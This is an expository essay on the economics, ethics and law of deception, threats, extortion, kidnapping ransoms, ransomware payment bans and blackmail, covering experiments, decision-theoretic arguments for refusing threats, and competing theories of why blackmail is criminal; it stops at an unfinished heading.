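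Repeated dealing gives people another reason to be honest. Suppose a wholesaler could make an extra $1,000 by misdescribing one delivery, and the customer's trust is worth $200 a month to him. If the relationship has a 90 per cent chance of continuing each month, he can expect nine more months, worth $1,800, so he tells the truth. With an 80 per cent chance, he can expect only four more months, worth $800, and the lie pays. It also pays at 90 per cent if the customer has only a 50 per cent chance of discovering it, because the expected loss falls to $900.

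Reputation therefore restrains lies about facts much more than lies about limits. A buyer will find out about a leaking roof when it rains, but a seller has no similar way to learn that a buyer who said he "couldn't go above $16,000" would have paid $20,000.

### How much people actually lie

Gneezy's *Deception* (2005) tested whether people lie whenever it pays. Gneezy paired students and told one of each pair, the sender, how two options would divide money between them. The sender then told the other student, the receiver, which option would earn the receiver more. The receiver, who knew nothing else about the options, chose one. In the first version, option A paid the sender $5 and the receiver $6, and option B reversed these amounts, so a sender who lied successfully gained $1 and cost the receiver $1. Gneezy changed the amounts in two other versions and ran each with 75 pairs. Other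 participants chose directly between the same pairs of options, without deceiving anyone.

| If the receiver believes the lie | Senders who lied | Took the same money when no lie was needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sender gains $1, receiver loses $1 | 36% | 66% |
| Sender gains $1, receiver loses $10 | 17% | 42% |
| Sender gains $10, receiver loses $10 | 52% | 90% |

About four in five receivers followed the advice, so a lie usually worked. Even so, many senders told the truth at their own expense. They lied more when they had more to gain and less when the lie would do more harm. Many people who would have taken the money openly would not lie to get it.

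Gneezy concluded that people weigh the consequences of a lie, including its consequences for others. The last column of the table allows another reading, because the harm also affected how many people wanted the selfish outcome. Dividing the share who lied by the share who took the money openly gives about 55, 40 and 58 per cent. Sjaak Hurkens and Navin Kartik ran the game again in Spain and argued in 2009 that the results are consistent with just two kinds of people, those who never lie and those who lie whenever they prefer the result.

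A later review, *The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019), combined 565 such experiments, covering about 44,000 choices in sender-receiver games and in tasks where people report private coin flips, dice rolls or test scores. It also found that dishonesty varied with the size of the reward and the effects on others. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, objected that even experiments with the same simple design, such as reporting a coin flip, differ too much for an average to mean anything. That objection weakens any single figure for how often people lie, but it applies less to Gneezy's comparison because he changed only the amounts of money.

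People often misstate their positions strategically in haggling experiments. Roy Radner and Andrew Schotter's *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* (1989) reports eight experiments with the sealed-offer game. People behaved broadly as Chatterjee and Samuelson's formulas predict and captured a large part of the possible gains. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* found that people shaded their offers even when the rules made honesty the best strategy whatever the other side did. They may do so out of habit.

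People do better when they can talk first. Valley, Thompson and colleagues, in *How communication improves efficiency in bargaining games* (2002), found that players beat the theoretical maximum in the same game, especially when they talked face to face. Farrell and Rabin took an earlier version of this result as a sign that some people tell the truth even when lying would gain them more. In their own analysis, Valley and colleagues point more specifically to pairs often using the conversation to agree on a single price that both would then submit. Myerson and Satterthwaite's result applies to people who misstate their values whenever they would gain by it, so people who sometimes pass up that gain can exceed the maximum.

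Victims may also punish deception more than their loss alone would explain. In an experiment by Jordi Brandts and Gary Charness, *Truth or consequences* (2003), one player announced a move and then either made it or made a different one. Other players were more willing to give up money to punish an unfair move if it followed a false announcement. A liar who considers only the chance of losing future business may therefore underestimate the risk.

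### False threats

A false threat is a lie about what will happen if the target refuses. The speaker can lie about their means, as when the bank robber in New York passed off a glass of tap water as acid, or about their intentions.

Farrell and Rabin use two tests for statements of intention. A statement is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if being believed gives the speaker a reason to act on it. "I'm going to the Italian place", said to a friend you want to eat with, passes both tests. A hunter's statement that she will join a stag hunt passes only the second. If her companion believes her and goes after the stag, joining in is worth 9 to her and hunting rabbits is worth 8. The statement fails the first test because, even if she means to hunt rabbits, she wants her companion to believe her, go after the stag and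 leave the rabbits to her.

The man with the matches fails both tests. He wants his neighbour to believe him whether or not he means it. If she believes him, she pays and he doesn't have to carry out the threat. If she refuses, burning the shed still costs him $1,000. A bluff like his works only because some people who make the same threat mean it.

Suppose that 100 men could each threaten to burn a different neighbour's shed, and that 20 of them have irrevocably committed themselves to doing so if refused. The neighbours know these numbers but not which men are committed. If only the 20 made threats, every threat would be sincere, and every neighbour who received one would pay the $4,000. But the other 80 could then each collect $4,000 by making the same threat. Once more than 30 of them do so, fewer than 40 per cent of the threats are sincere. That is below the neighbours' critical risk,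 so they do better to refuse. Each bluffer makes the sincere threats less believable, but has no reason to hold back if he loses nothing by bluffing.

If all 100 make threats, each threat has a 20 per cent chance of being sincere. Every neighbour refuses, because refusing costs each of them $2,000 on average and paying costs $4,000. The bluffers back down and lose nothing. The 20 committed men burn the sheds and lose $1,000 each. The neighbours lose 20 sheds worth $200,000 in total, whereas they would have paid only $80,000 if nobody had bluffed.

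A sincere threatener can try to show that he isn't bluffing, for instance by letting the neighbour inspect the device that will start the fire. This helps only until bluffers learn to build convincing fakes. The calculation also assumes that the 20 men committed themselves before they knew how the neighbours would respond. If they had expected everyone to refuse, they would have had no reason to commit.

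## Refusing to pay: when it deters and when it fails

A careful threatener would consider how likely his neighbours are to give in before committing himself to a threat, and would leave them alone if the chance was too low. Targets can therefore protect themselves by refusing to give in, but those who refuse and are threatened anyway suffer badly.

### When a threat is worth making

Suppose the man demands $4,000 and has bound himself to burn the shed of anyone who refuses, and each neighbour pays with probability q. He gains 4 if she pays and loses 1 if she refuses, so on average a threat is worth

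4q − (1 − q) = 5q − 1.

This is positive only if q is above 0.2. If fewer than one neighbour in five would pay, he does better not to commit himself, so he doesn't burn any sheds.

In general, a threat is worth making if the probability that the target pays is greater than the cost of carrying out the threat divided by the sum of that cost and the demand. Retaliation raises this threshold. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice can destroy Bob's $10,000 at a cost of $500 to herself, and she demands $1,000. Her threat is worth making if Bob pays more than a third of the time. If he is certain to retaliate for the destruction by costing her another $2,000, he would have to pay more than five-sevenths of the time.

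Arrest is a stronger deterrent because police can also arrest a threatener who has collected his money. If every threat carried an expected penalty of 3, whether or not the neighbour paid, the man would profit only if more than 80 per cent of his neighbours paid. With an expected penalty above 4, no threat would be worth making even if everybody paid.

Refusal does not stop bluffers in the same way, but they burn no sheds either.

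### Why a policy can be right when each refusal is costly

A neighbour who faces a threatener bound to carry out his threat loses $10,000 by refusing and $4,000 by paying. Her refusal cannot deter the threat, because he has already made it. A policy of always refusing can still save money if it deters enough future threats. Suppose the residents of a town receive 100 threats a year if they always pay, which costs them $400,000. If they always refuse, each threat that still arrives costs $10,000, so refusing costs less only if it prevents more than 60 per cent of threats. If it prevents 90 per cent, the residents lose only $100,000 a year, but ten of them lose sheds that they could have saved for $4,000 each.

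To work this well, a policy of refusal needs threateners who

- know about the policy and believe it;
- respond to incentives, and are not acting out of spite, for publicity or under a commitment they have already made;
- cannot tell which targets are likely to pay.

If 95 residents out of 100 would refuse but the man can pick out the other five, he can threaten only those five and collect $20,000 without burning any sheds. Known refusers are then safe, which gives each resident a reason to become one. If he can't tell them apart, everyone's safety depends on how many would pay. Suppose that 25 of the 100 would. He threatens them all, collects $100,000 and spends $75,000 on burning sheds. The residents lose $850,000, more than twice what they would have lost if they had all paid. If six of the payers had refused too, he would have expected a loss and made no threats. So even when most people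 refuse, the group can lose more than if everyone had paid, unless enough refuse to make the threats unprofitable.

No single refusal among the 25 payers would have stopped him. Refusing would have cost each payer another $6,000, and most of any benefit would have gone to other people. *Factors of extortion scenarios* therefore treats measures against extortion as a public good, which people are tempted to let others provide.

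The conflict is harsher in kidnapping. *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2012) cites an estimate by Patrick Brandt and Todd Sandler that each concession to kidnappers leads to two or three more abductions. A family that believed this might still pay to save its own relative, even though strangers would be kidnapped as a result. A bank or government that expects many demands has more reason to think about later ones.

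### The decision-theoretic case for refusal

Some decision theorists argue that a rational victim would refuse to pay even without a law or a commitment device. They reject causal decision theory, under which an agent should choose the act with the best consequences. A victim who follows that theory will pay 4 to avoid losing 10 once she faces a credible threat. But if the threatener chose her because he predicted that she would pay, her readiness to pay is the reason she was threatened.

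Under functional decision theory, developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that output matters, including in other people's predictions. Under updateless decision theory, proposed by Wei Dai, an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned what situation it was in. An agent following either theory may refuse a threat that a causal decision theorist would give in to.

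The strength of this case depends on how well the threatener predicts who will pay. Suppose he is right about each neighbour with probability a, and makes a binding threat only when he expects payment. A neighbour who would pay receives a threat with probability a and loses 4a on average. One who would refuse receives a threat only when he misjudges her, so she loses 10(1 − a) on average. If he is right 90 per cent of the time, the refuser loses 1 on average and the payer 3.6. The refuser does better if he is right more than about 71 per cent of the time.

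Even with 90 per cent accuracy, he threatens one refuser in ten by mistake. She can see that his prediction was wrong, and that refusing will now cost her $6,000 more than paying. An updateless agent refuses anyway. If she made an exception for threats she had already received, her policy would be to pay, and a good predictor would have foreseen that. Critics reply that she is giving up $6,000 to influence a prediction the man has already made. A causal decision theorist can agree that being known to refuse is an advantage, and would commit to refusing in advance. The theorist denies only that refusing is rational for someone who has not made that commitment.

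Another objection is that the threatener can have a policy too. He might bind himself to threaten everyone and punish every refusal, whatever he predicts. If his neighbour can see this, she may decide to pay him while still refusing anyone whom a refusal would have deterred. The table shows the payoffs when each side has two possible policies, with the threatener's first.

| | She always refuses | She pays only stubborn threateners |
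|---|---|---|
| He threatens only people who would pay him | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| He threatens everyone and punishes refusal | (−1, −10) | (4, −4) |

In one equilibrium, she always refuses and he leaves her alone. In the other, he is stubborn and she pays. If each insists on the policy that suits them, he burns the shed. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious solution even for agents that can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly. It also reports an argument that the worse predictor has the advantage, because a man who cannot foresee his neighbour's response cannot be deterred by it, while she can foresee that he will carry out his threat.

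Defenders of refusal can answer that paying stubborn people gives others a reason to become stubborn. That is a good reason not to pay if stubbornness is usually a tactic. But it doesn't apply to people who would have made the threat anyway, and the theory gives no estimate of how many there are. For the town, refusing is the better policy only if such people make fewer than 40 of the 100 threats.

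The argument also requires a way to tell threats from trade. A seller who refused every demand backed by a commitment would turn away Schelling's buyer with his $16,000, and lose the $1,000 she would have gained from the sale. To avoid this, she must refuse only demands that would leave her worse off than the default, but the parties often disagree about what the default is. Two agents that never yield to extortion could each take the other for an extortionist, and both would feel bound to hold out.

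*Factors of extortion scenarios* adds that the same reasoning may count against making threats. Suppose an agent does not yet know whether it will be the man or the neighbour, and expects others who reason as it does to make the same choice. A successful threat moves $4,000 from one role to the other, so the agent gains nothing on average, while a failed threat costs the two of them $11,000 in total. An updateless agent might therefore never use extortion, even after learning that it is the one who can make the threat. This argument requires the agents' decisions to be strongly correlated, and there is little reason to expect that of a kidnapper and his victim's government.

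### Do no-concessions policies prevent kidnappings?

Since 1973, when members of Black September killed two American diplomats in Khartoum, the United States has had a policy of making no concessions to terrorists who hold hostages. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, gives three reasons why it might not deter kidnappers: they may not know about it, believe it or care. His evidence includes a database of 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016. Remote tribal groups or individuals, some of them mentally disturbed, carried out 18 of these. They had probably never heard of the policy.

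Some kidnappers have had reason to doubt a government's refusal to pay. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran, hoping Iran would get American hostages in Lebanon released. The captors freed some hostages while kidnappers seized more. *Paying terrorist ransoms*, a review of 20 countries, found that governments often say one thing about ransoms and do another.

Jenkins considers indifference the most important of the three reasons. Unknown perpetrators, apparently mostly criminals after cash, carried out 118 of the 356 kidnappings. They could collect ransom from a family or an employer, since the policy covers only the government. Terrorists may also want publicity, a human shield or a concession from another government, and can get these whatever Washington does.

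New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) examined the cases of 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates had taken hostage since 2001. It found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken. The hostages included 225 Americans and 137 Britons, whose governments refuse to pay, as well as 148 Italians and 143 French people. These are raw counts, which also depend on how many people from each country were within reach and how much the kidnappers hated each country's government.

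The harm to hostages from refusing to pay is easier to see. Jihadist groups freed 81 per cent of their hostages from the European Union, excluding Britain, but only 25 per cent of the Americans and 33 per cent of the Britons. Islamic State released 14 of the 16 continental Europeans it held in Syria. It murdered three of its four American hostages there, and the fourth died in captivity. Hostility to the United States may explain part of this difference, but France was also at war with jihadist groups, and its citizens fared better.

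Other researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about deterrence. Jenkins describes a 2015 study in which Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton at West Point concluded that jihadists mostly seize whoever is available, and that nationality affects what happens to hostages more than who is taken. In a 2016 study, Brandt, Sandler and Justin George used a statistical model of kidnapping rates over time to estimate that kidnappers' success in winning concessions led to between 64 and 87 per cent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries.

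These findings conflict less than they seem to if kidnappers cannot choose their victims by nationality. Kidnappers would then respond to the average chance of payment across all Westerners, just as the man with the matches responds to the average across the town. One country's decision to pay or refuse would raise or lower the risk for all Westerners, although its own hostages would suffer the consequences of a refusal. Kidnapping rates could therefore be similar across countries even if refusal deters kidnappers, because every country would share the benefit.

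This doesn't fully reconcile the studies, because Brandt and colleagues also found that kidnappings rose specifically among citizens of countries that made concessions. Jenkins suggests another explanation, that al-Qaeda's kidnappers were operating in North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans. Countries' behaviour also differed less than their official policies imply. From 2001 to 2013, kidnappers won concessions in about 11 per cent of cases involving Americans and 24 per cent of those involving citizens of ten countries reported to pay.

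Refusal may also redirect kidnappers to other targets. When Argentina's government took a hard line in the early 1970s, guerrillas switched from kidnapping officials to kidnapping business executives, whose companies paid. Ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions.

Jenkins concludes that the fate of the kidnappers matters most. American families routinely paid ransoms in domestic kidnappings, yet the crime stayed uncommon because the police usually caught the kidnappers and courts punished them severely. We would expect this when threateners are punished even if they collect, and it suggests that families can pay ransoms to save their relatives without causing a wave of kidnappings if the police catch enough of the kidnappers.

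### Italy freezes the victims' assets

Like the bank locks that staff could not override, a 1991 Italian law was meant to make people unable to comply with demands. It required magistrates to freeze the assets of kidnapping victims and their close relatives, which some magistrates had already been doing at their own discretion. The law also restricted insurance.

Kidnappings did fall, but they had started to fall long before the law. Barbieri and Mete's database in *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta* (2021), a study of the Calabrian mafia, records 511 kidnappings for ransom throughout Italy between 1974 and 1984, about 46 a year. In the next ten years there were 102, about ten a year, and few after that. Barbieri and Mete regard the law as a weak explanation and give more weight to political pressure on the government and to changes in law enforcement, including an ambush at Luino in which armed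 officers killed four men before they could carry out a kidnapping.

A gang kidnapped Cesare Casella in January 1988 and first demanded eight billion lire. That August his family paid one billion, which the kidnappers called a first instalment. A magistrate then froze the relatives' bank accounts, three years before the law made this compulsory. The gang held Casella for 743 days, until he freed himself and reached a nearby house.

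Detotto and colleagues studied the law's effect on how long kidnappings lasted, using 134 cases in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010 in which the victim survived. They expected the law to shorten kidnappings, because kidnappers have less reason to hold a hostage if the family cannot raise more money over time. They found no significant effect in their main model. When they accounted for kidnappings getting longer over the years, a kidnapping after the law was about three times as likely to end at any given moment as one before it. But only about 17 cases came after the law, and these were either very short or very long, at around 200 days on average. The kidnappers may have settled for quick cash in some cases and waited in others while the family borrowed from friends.

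The study cannot show whether the law prevented kidnappings, because it includes only people who were kidnapped. The law also did not stop all payments. Families could find money elsewhere or avoid reporting the crime, and Barbieri and Mete think it highly likely that payments continued, some from secret state funds. A freeze deters kidnappers only if they expect it to prevent payment, and captives' families have a strong reason to get round it.

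### How insurers keep ransoms low

Insurers instead let families and employers pay but try to keep ransoms low. *Governing kidnap for ransom* (Shortland, 2016) describes how insurers at Lloyd's of London do this without a government regulator. They have a commercial motive, because unusually large ransoms set off kidnapping booms, which make the insurance unprofitable.

Suppose it costs a gang $20,000 to seize and guard a hostage, counting the risk of arrest. A ransom of $30,000 leaves it a profit of $10,000, while one of $300,000 leaves it $280,000 and gives every other gang in the area a reason to try kidnapping. The family gets its relative back in both cases. Keeping ransoms low therefore reduces the harm to future victims without sacrificing the present one.

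An insurer that handles many cases has a reason to care how its payments affect future kidnappings, but it can still leave the restraint to its competitors. If it overpays to free one client quickly, kidnappers will expect more from everybody. According to Good Authority's *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market*, Lloyd's addresses this by setting common rules and excluding any insurance syndicate that breaks them and imposes costs on the others. Most of these kidnappings end with a payment of thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, far less than companies paid in Argentina.

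This is good evidence that people can limit ransoms without banning them, but it doesn't show how many kidnappings the system prevents. Insurance may also encourage some payments that would not otherwise have happened. The method depends on secrecy. Victims avoid talking about their cases for fear of attracting other criminals, so outsiders can't easily check the results.

### Ransomware and the British ban

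Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals a victim's data so that criminals can demand money for its return or for keeping it private. They are harder to deter than the man with the matches. If the victim refuses, they can withhold the key or publish the data, which costs them almost nothing. Their main expense is the attack. If an attack cost $5,000 and the usual ransom were $100,000, attacks would be profitable as long as more than one victim in twenty paid.

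Victims have been paying less often. Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) cites the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis, which put total payments in 2025 at about $820 million, the second annual fall in a row. Fewer than 30 per cent of victims paid, the lowest rate on record. That may still be well above the rate at which attacks stop being profitable. Payments could also fall because victims have better backups and so lose less by refusing.

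The UK government wants to push the rate down further. In December 2026, it announced a ban on ransomware payments by public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and councils, and by operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world* says the ban will make these organisations less attractive targets. The ban will be part of a National Security Bill, but Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* says the government gave no timetable and did not explain how it would enforce the ban. Eastern Eye's *UK plans ransomware payment ban for hospitals, schools and councils* reports that offenders could face fines or other sanctions, and that the ban is expected to cover threats to publish stolen data even if the victim's computers still work. Other businesses will still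 be allowed to pay because the government considers a wider ban disproportionate.

In an earlier public consultation, 72 per cent of respondents supported the ban and 60 per cent thought it would deter attacks on the organisations it covered, according to Mondaq's *The UK's Ransomware Strategy*. Specialists at a 2025 workshop held by RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, were less confident. Some argued that most attackers are opportunists who do not single out Britain, and that British victims are probably less than a tenth of the world total. If 30 per cent of victims worldwide paid, and the organisations covered by the ban made up 2 per cent of victims and paid at the same rate, stopping all their payments would lower the worldwide rate only from 30 to 29.4 per cent, a drop that attackers who choose their targets at random would hardly notice.

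Attackers who choose their targets can tell a hospital from a private company. If they believe the hospital will not pay, it should be safer, but they may attack the company instead, much as Argentina's guerrillas turned to executives. James Neilson of the security company OPSWAT expects this, and points out that many public bodies already refuse to pay. For them, the ban mainly makes an existing policy more believable.

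The credibility of a ban on ransom payments will depend on the worst cases. A hospital that cannot treat patients until it recovers its records may lose far more by refusing than the ransom would cost. Respondents to the consultation were divided over exemptions. An exemption for emergencies could save lives, but it would also reward attackers for causing them. Without an exemption, the government must be prepared to punish a hospital for paying to protect its patients, and attackers may doubt that it would.

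The government also plans to make medium-sized and large businesses report attacks within 72 hours and disclose any ransom they pay. It believes many attacks go unreported. Better records could show whether attacks fall in the sectors banned from paying, and whether they rise elsewhere.

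## Why blackmail is forbidden

Blackmail laws punish the person who makes the demand, even when he threatens to do something lawful, whereas the British ban will punish targets for paying. Katz (1993), in *Blackmail and Other Forms of Arm-Twisting*, gives the standard example. A busybody threatens to tell a man's wife about his affair unless the man pays him $10,000. The busybody could lawfully have told her, announced that he was going to tell her, or asked the man for money without mentioning the affair. He commits a crime only by combining the announcement with the request for money.

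Acts that are lawful on their own often make a crime when combined. Hardin points out in *Blackmailing for Mutual Good* that people may own a gun and fire it, but may not kill someone with it. The harm in a shooting is obvious, but it is harder to say what harm a busybody does by charging a husband $10,000 to keep a secret from his wife. The husband may think the price a bargain, and if he pays, he is better off than if the busybody had simply told her. We need to explain why the law forbids this deal but permits the disclosure that the deal prevents.

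In *Blackmail*, Berman (2011) separates a legal puzzle from a moral one. Some disclosures are lawful but wrong, such as telling a man's colleagues that he is gay when he has kept it private. In such cases we only have to explain why the law punishes the threat but not the disclosure, and there are several possible reasons. For example, a ban on cruel gossip would restrict speech and swamp the courts much more than a ban on selling silence would. A threat to reveal an affair is harder to explain, because many people think it permissible to tell a wife that her husband is unfaithful. We then also have to explain how it can be wrong to threaten something that would not be wrong to do.

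### The wording of the crime

Under section 21 of England's Theft Act 1968, a person commits blackmail by making "any unwarranted demand with menaces" in order to gain something or cause someone a loss. "Menaces" covers threats of almost anything unpleasant, not only violence. A demand is unwarranted unless the person making it believes both "that he has reasonable grounds for making the demand" and "that the use of the menaces is a proper means of reinforcing the demand". The maximum sentence is 14 years in prison.

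This test depends on what the defendant believed. A builder who threatens to sue a client over a bill he believes she owes is not guilty of blackmail, even if he is wrong about the debt. If he instead threatens to tell her husband about an affair unless she pays, he may still believe he has good grounds for the demand, but he would struggle to persuade a jury that he thought the threat was a proper way to collect the money. English courts do not accept that a defendant thought a threat was proper if he knew the threatened act was a crime.

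Robinson, Cahill and Bartels, in *Competing Theories of Blackmail*, compared the laws of the fifty American states, the District of Columbia and the federal government. All 52 prohibit demanding money in return for silence, and 33 also cover threats meant to make the target do something other than pay. Most of the 52 make exceptions, including 22 that let people use such threats to recover what they are owed. Another 20 have a wider exception for people who act in good faith, for instance to make the target stop misbehaving or put right a wrong. A theory of blackmail should therefore explain these exceptions as well as the crime.

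### Effort wasted on secrets

Douglas Ginsburg and Paul Shechtman argued that blackmail wastes resources. Suppose a blackmailer spends $200 to uncover something that the target will pay $300 to suppress. The blackmailer gains $100 and the target loses $300. Together they are $200 poorer, and nobody else has learned anything. The economist Ronald Coase endorsed the argument. It fits the case of a photographer who waits outside hotels because adulterous couples pay him to suppress his pictures. Steven Shavell added that if blackmail were legal, people would spend too much hiding their secrets, or give up harmless activities that might embarrass them.

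The obvious objection is that some blackmailers spend nothing, like a busybody who happens to see the husband with his lover. Ginsburg and Shechtman replied that the busybody would still have to spend money to publish the secret if the husband refused to pay, and that he would do so only to prepare for his next act of blackmail. This reply is weak because posting a photograph costs almost nothing, as Shavell observed, and a blackmailer may carry out his threat from spite. Berman adds that a reputation for carrying out threats is useful in ordinary business too. Shavell's own argument covers secrets that people discover by accident, but only when the secret concerns something harmless. If the secret concerns something harmful, such as cheating customers, we may be glad that the fear of blackmail discourages it.

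Even if blackmail is wasteful, that alone doesn't justify sending blackmailers to prison. Joseph Isenbergh argued that it might be enough for courts to refuse to enforce their deals, because targets would then have little reason to trust a blackmailer's promise of silence. He also thought a criminal ban could make the promise more believable. Suppose the husband would pay $10,000 for certain silence. If courts merely refused to enforce the deal, he might see a 70% chance that the busybody would talk anyway, so he would pay at most $3,000. If blackmail were a crime, a busybody who talked after taking the money would give the husband a reason to report him. The chance of his talking might fall to 10%, and the husband would pay up to $9,000.

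However, the prospect of prison discourages people from making the demand at all. A professional blackmailer might also keep his promises without any law, to reassure future targets. In a formal model by Fernando Gómez and Juan-José Ganuza, criminal punishment reduces blackmail more than a rule that lets targets reclaim their payments, but the model assumes that suing costs the target nothing and exposes him to no further embarrassment. Berman concludes that the economic effect of the ban is uncertain.

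### Blackmailers as private police

A blackmailer who finds out about a crime can do some of the work of the police. An embezzler should be willing to pay the blackmailer as much as he would pay to avoid the legal punishment, so the blackmailer in effect collects a fine and keeps it. William Landes and Richard Posner considered in 1975 whether the law should allow this as a form of private enforcement.

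One danger of allowing blackmail is too much enforcement. Suppose the fine for an offence is $10,000 and the police catch one offender in ten, so an offence costs the offender $1,000 on average. If blackmailers find another four in ten and charge them $10,000 each, the average cost rises to $5,000, five times what the state intended. Landes and Posner also warned that private enforcers would have a reason to fabricate evidence or lure people into committing offences.

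The state could respond by lowering the fine, so over-enforcement is not a decisive reason for a ban. For serious crimes, the greater danger is that blackmail will replace enforcement. A killer facing life in prison might own only $1,000, and a blackmailer who accepts it leaves him free. Whether blackmail strengthens or weakens deterrence depends on how many of these blackmailers would otherwise have gone to the police. Posner later conceded that the economic case against blackmailing undetected criminals was inconclusive, and relied instead on a presumption against changing laws that nobody has shown to be inefficient. Berman replies that this is a fair reason not to campaign for a change, but it doesn't explain the law. The enforcement argument also barely applies to the affair, where there is usually no law to enforce.

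### Bargaining with someone else's claim

James Lindgren argued in 1984 that a blackmailer bargains with leverage that belongs to someone else. When a busybody demands money from a husband to keep a secret from his wife, the husband pays because he fears her reaction. The busybody has no part in their dispute, yet he takes the money and the wife gets nothing. This explains why a builder may threaten to sue for money he is owed, since the claim is his own. It also explains why a prosecutor may offer a plea bargain, since she uses the public's claim for the public's benefit.

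Hardin objects that Lindgren sorts the cases well but never shows why the sorting matters morally. If it is wrong to sell the wife's leverage, it isn't clear why people may waste it by keeping quiet for nothing, since she is just as ignorant either way. A defender could answer that we already make this distinction elsewhere, since we think a lawyer who takes a bribe to drop a client's case does something worse than one who forgets about it. But the lawyer owes the client a duty, while the busybody may owe the wife none. Lindgren admitted that the moral basis of his theory was unclear.

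The theory that blackmail is wrong because the blackmailer bargains with someone else's leverage also misses some cases. Berman imagines Nazis who threaten to march through a town where many Holocaust survivors live unless the residents pay them to stay away. The marchers would be using only their own right to demonstrate.

### Power over the target

George Fletcher argues that blackmail is wrong because the blackmailer dominates the target. A disclosure happens once, but a blackmailer who keeps the secret can make further demands, so the target has to live under his power. His promise to stop is therefore doubtful, which makes the threat less profitable and, in Fletcher's view, criminal.

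Berman tests Fletcher's argument with a nominee for a judgeship who once smoked marijuana. Just before the vote, someone demands $10,000 to keep quiet about it. The nominee will not care who knows once he has the job, so the blackmailer cannot repeat the demand, but most people would still call it blackmail. Fletcher could reply that laws have to deal with the usual case, in which the blackmailer can demand more money later.

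A more serious difficulty is that parents, employers and prison guards also have power over other people, and the law permits or even creates that power. Fletcher therefore needs to explain what makes the blackmailer's power wrongful. When a critic pressed him, he listed coercion, exploitation, waste and unfair trading in other people's leverage. So the domination theory depends on the other theories to identify the wrong, although it still helps explain why a threat can hurt more than the disclosure itself.

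### The threatened act and the motive behind it

Katz compares the blackmailer to a thief, using a story that Berman retells. A burglar tells a man to reveal the combination of his safe or take a beating. The man chooses the beating because the contents have great sentimental value, and the burglar beats him savagely. The next night, a second burglar makes the same threat but then spots the combination on a scrap of paper. The man begs for a beating instead, but the burglar empties the safe. Katz thinks the first burglar deserves the heavier punishment, even though the victim preferred the beating to the theft, because we should judge wrongdoers by what they do or try to do, not by which of two wrongs the victim would rather suffer.

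The busybody also makes the husband choose between two wrongs: having his affair exposed, which is minor, or having $10,000 taken from him, which is as serious as theft. The husband's preference for paying does not make the taking less serious. But this argument works only if exposing the affair would be wrong. A baker who makes customers choose between paying and going without bread is not a thief, because refusing them free bread is not wrong. Katz answers that exposing the affair to punish the husband for not paying would be wrong, even if a friend of the wife could permissibly tell her about it.

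Berman builds a fuller theory on the blackmailer's state of mind. It has four steps:

1. It is wrong to harm someone knowingly unless you have thought about it properly and reasonably believe that the harm is justified.
2. It is wrong to threaten to do something wrong.
3. Someone who offers to keep the affair secret for money shows that he doesn't much care whether the wife ought to know, so he has probably not done the thinking that could justify telling her.
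4. If he told her, he would therefore probably be acting wrongly, so his threat is probably wrong too.

Telling a wife about her husband's affair is often permissible, but on this view the demand for money is evidence that the blackmailer would probably be wrong to tell her. The theory does not require that he intend to tell her, just as robbery does not require that the robber intend to use his gun.

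The inference in the third step can fail. Berman describes a friend of the wife who sincerely believes the wife should know, but who needs money for a child's emergency operation and offers to keep quiet if the husband pays. When he refuses, the friend tells the wife and is relieved. The disclosure was justified, so the friend did not threaten to do anything wrong. Berman would say that her offer was wrongful, because she was willing to hide what she thought the wife should hear. But that offer seems to wrong the wife, whereas the law treats the husband as the victim.

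A blackmailer might also believe that an adulterer deserves to suffer and that losing $10,000 would be as good a punishment as exposure. Berman accepts that such a demand could be permissible in principle, but replies that the blackmailer profits from making the punishment excessive and would have to explain what entitles him to impose it. That makes the excuse implausible in most cases, but the theory then depends on a generalisation about blackmailers.

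Wendy Gordon argued that we do not have to choose between theories in what she called the central case, where someone threatens to reveal a secret only to get money. Economists condemn the threat as wasteful. Those who judge acts by their intentions condemn the blackmailer for setting out to harm someone for gain, even if the exposure might have had good side effects. Berman objects that Gordon bases the wrong on the blackmailer's wish for money, which every shopkeeper shares. Gordon can answer that shopkeepers do not get money by threatening to harm their customers. Agreement between the theories is a good reason to keep the ban if each argument has some force by itself. It gives less guidance on other cases, where the theories disagree.

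### The case for legalisation

The libertarian economist Walter Block has argued in more than a dozen papers that blackmail should be legal. He holds that the state may punish only violence, or the threat of it, against people or their property, and that blackmail involves neither. A gossip may legally reveal a husband's affair, whereas a blackmailer first gives him a chance to prevent the disclosure. Block thinks it perverse to imprison the blackmailer and leave the gossip alone.

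Berman replies that few theorists of criminal law accept the first premise, and that Block is wrong to compare the blackmailer to a baker. A baker who keeps his bread wrongs nobody, while a person who reveals that a man is gay may wrong him badly. This is a good answer when the disclosure would be wrong, but when it would be permissible, the answer depends on a theory like Berman's own.

Block's point about choice holds if the busybody would otherwise have talked, because the husband then gains from the deal. If the busybody would have kept quiet, the husband loses. Suppose that 100 people each know a secret whose owner would pay up to $20,000 to keep it, and that ten of them would gossip for nothing. If the law prevented all blackmail, those ten disclosures would cost the owners $200,000. If blackmail were legal and all 100 people charged $10,000 for silence, the owners would pay $1 million.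 Ten owners would be better off than under the ban, and ninety would be worse off. As a group, the owners would gain from legalisation only if more than half of the people who knew their secrets would otherwise have talked. Hardin likewise thinks we should judge the rule by its overall effects rather than look for something inherently wrong in a single transaction.

### Four cases

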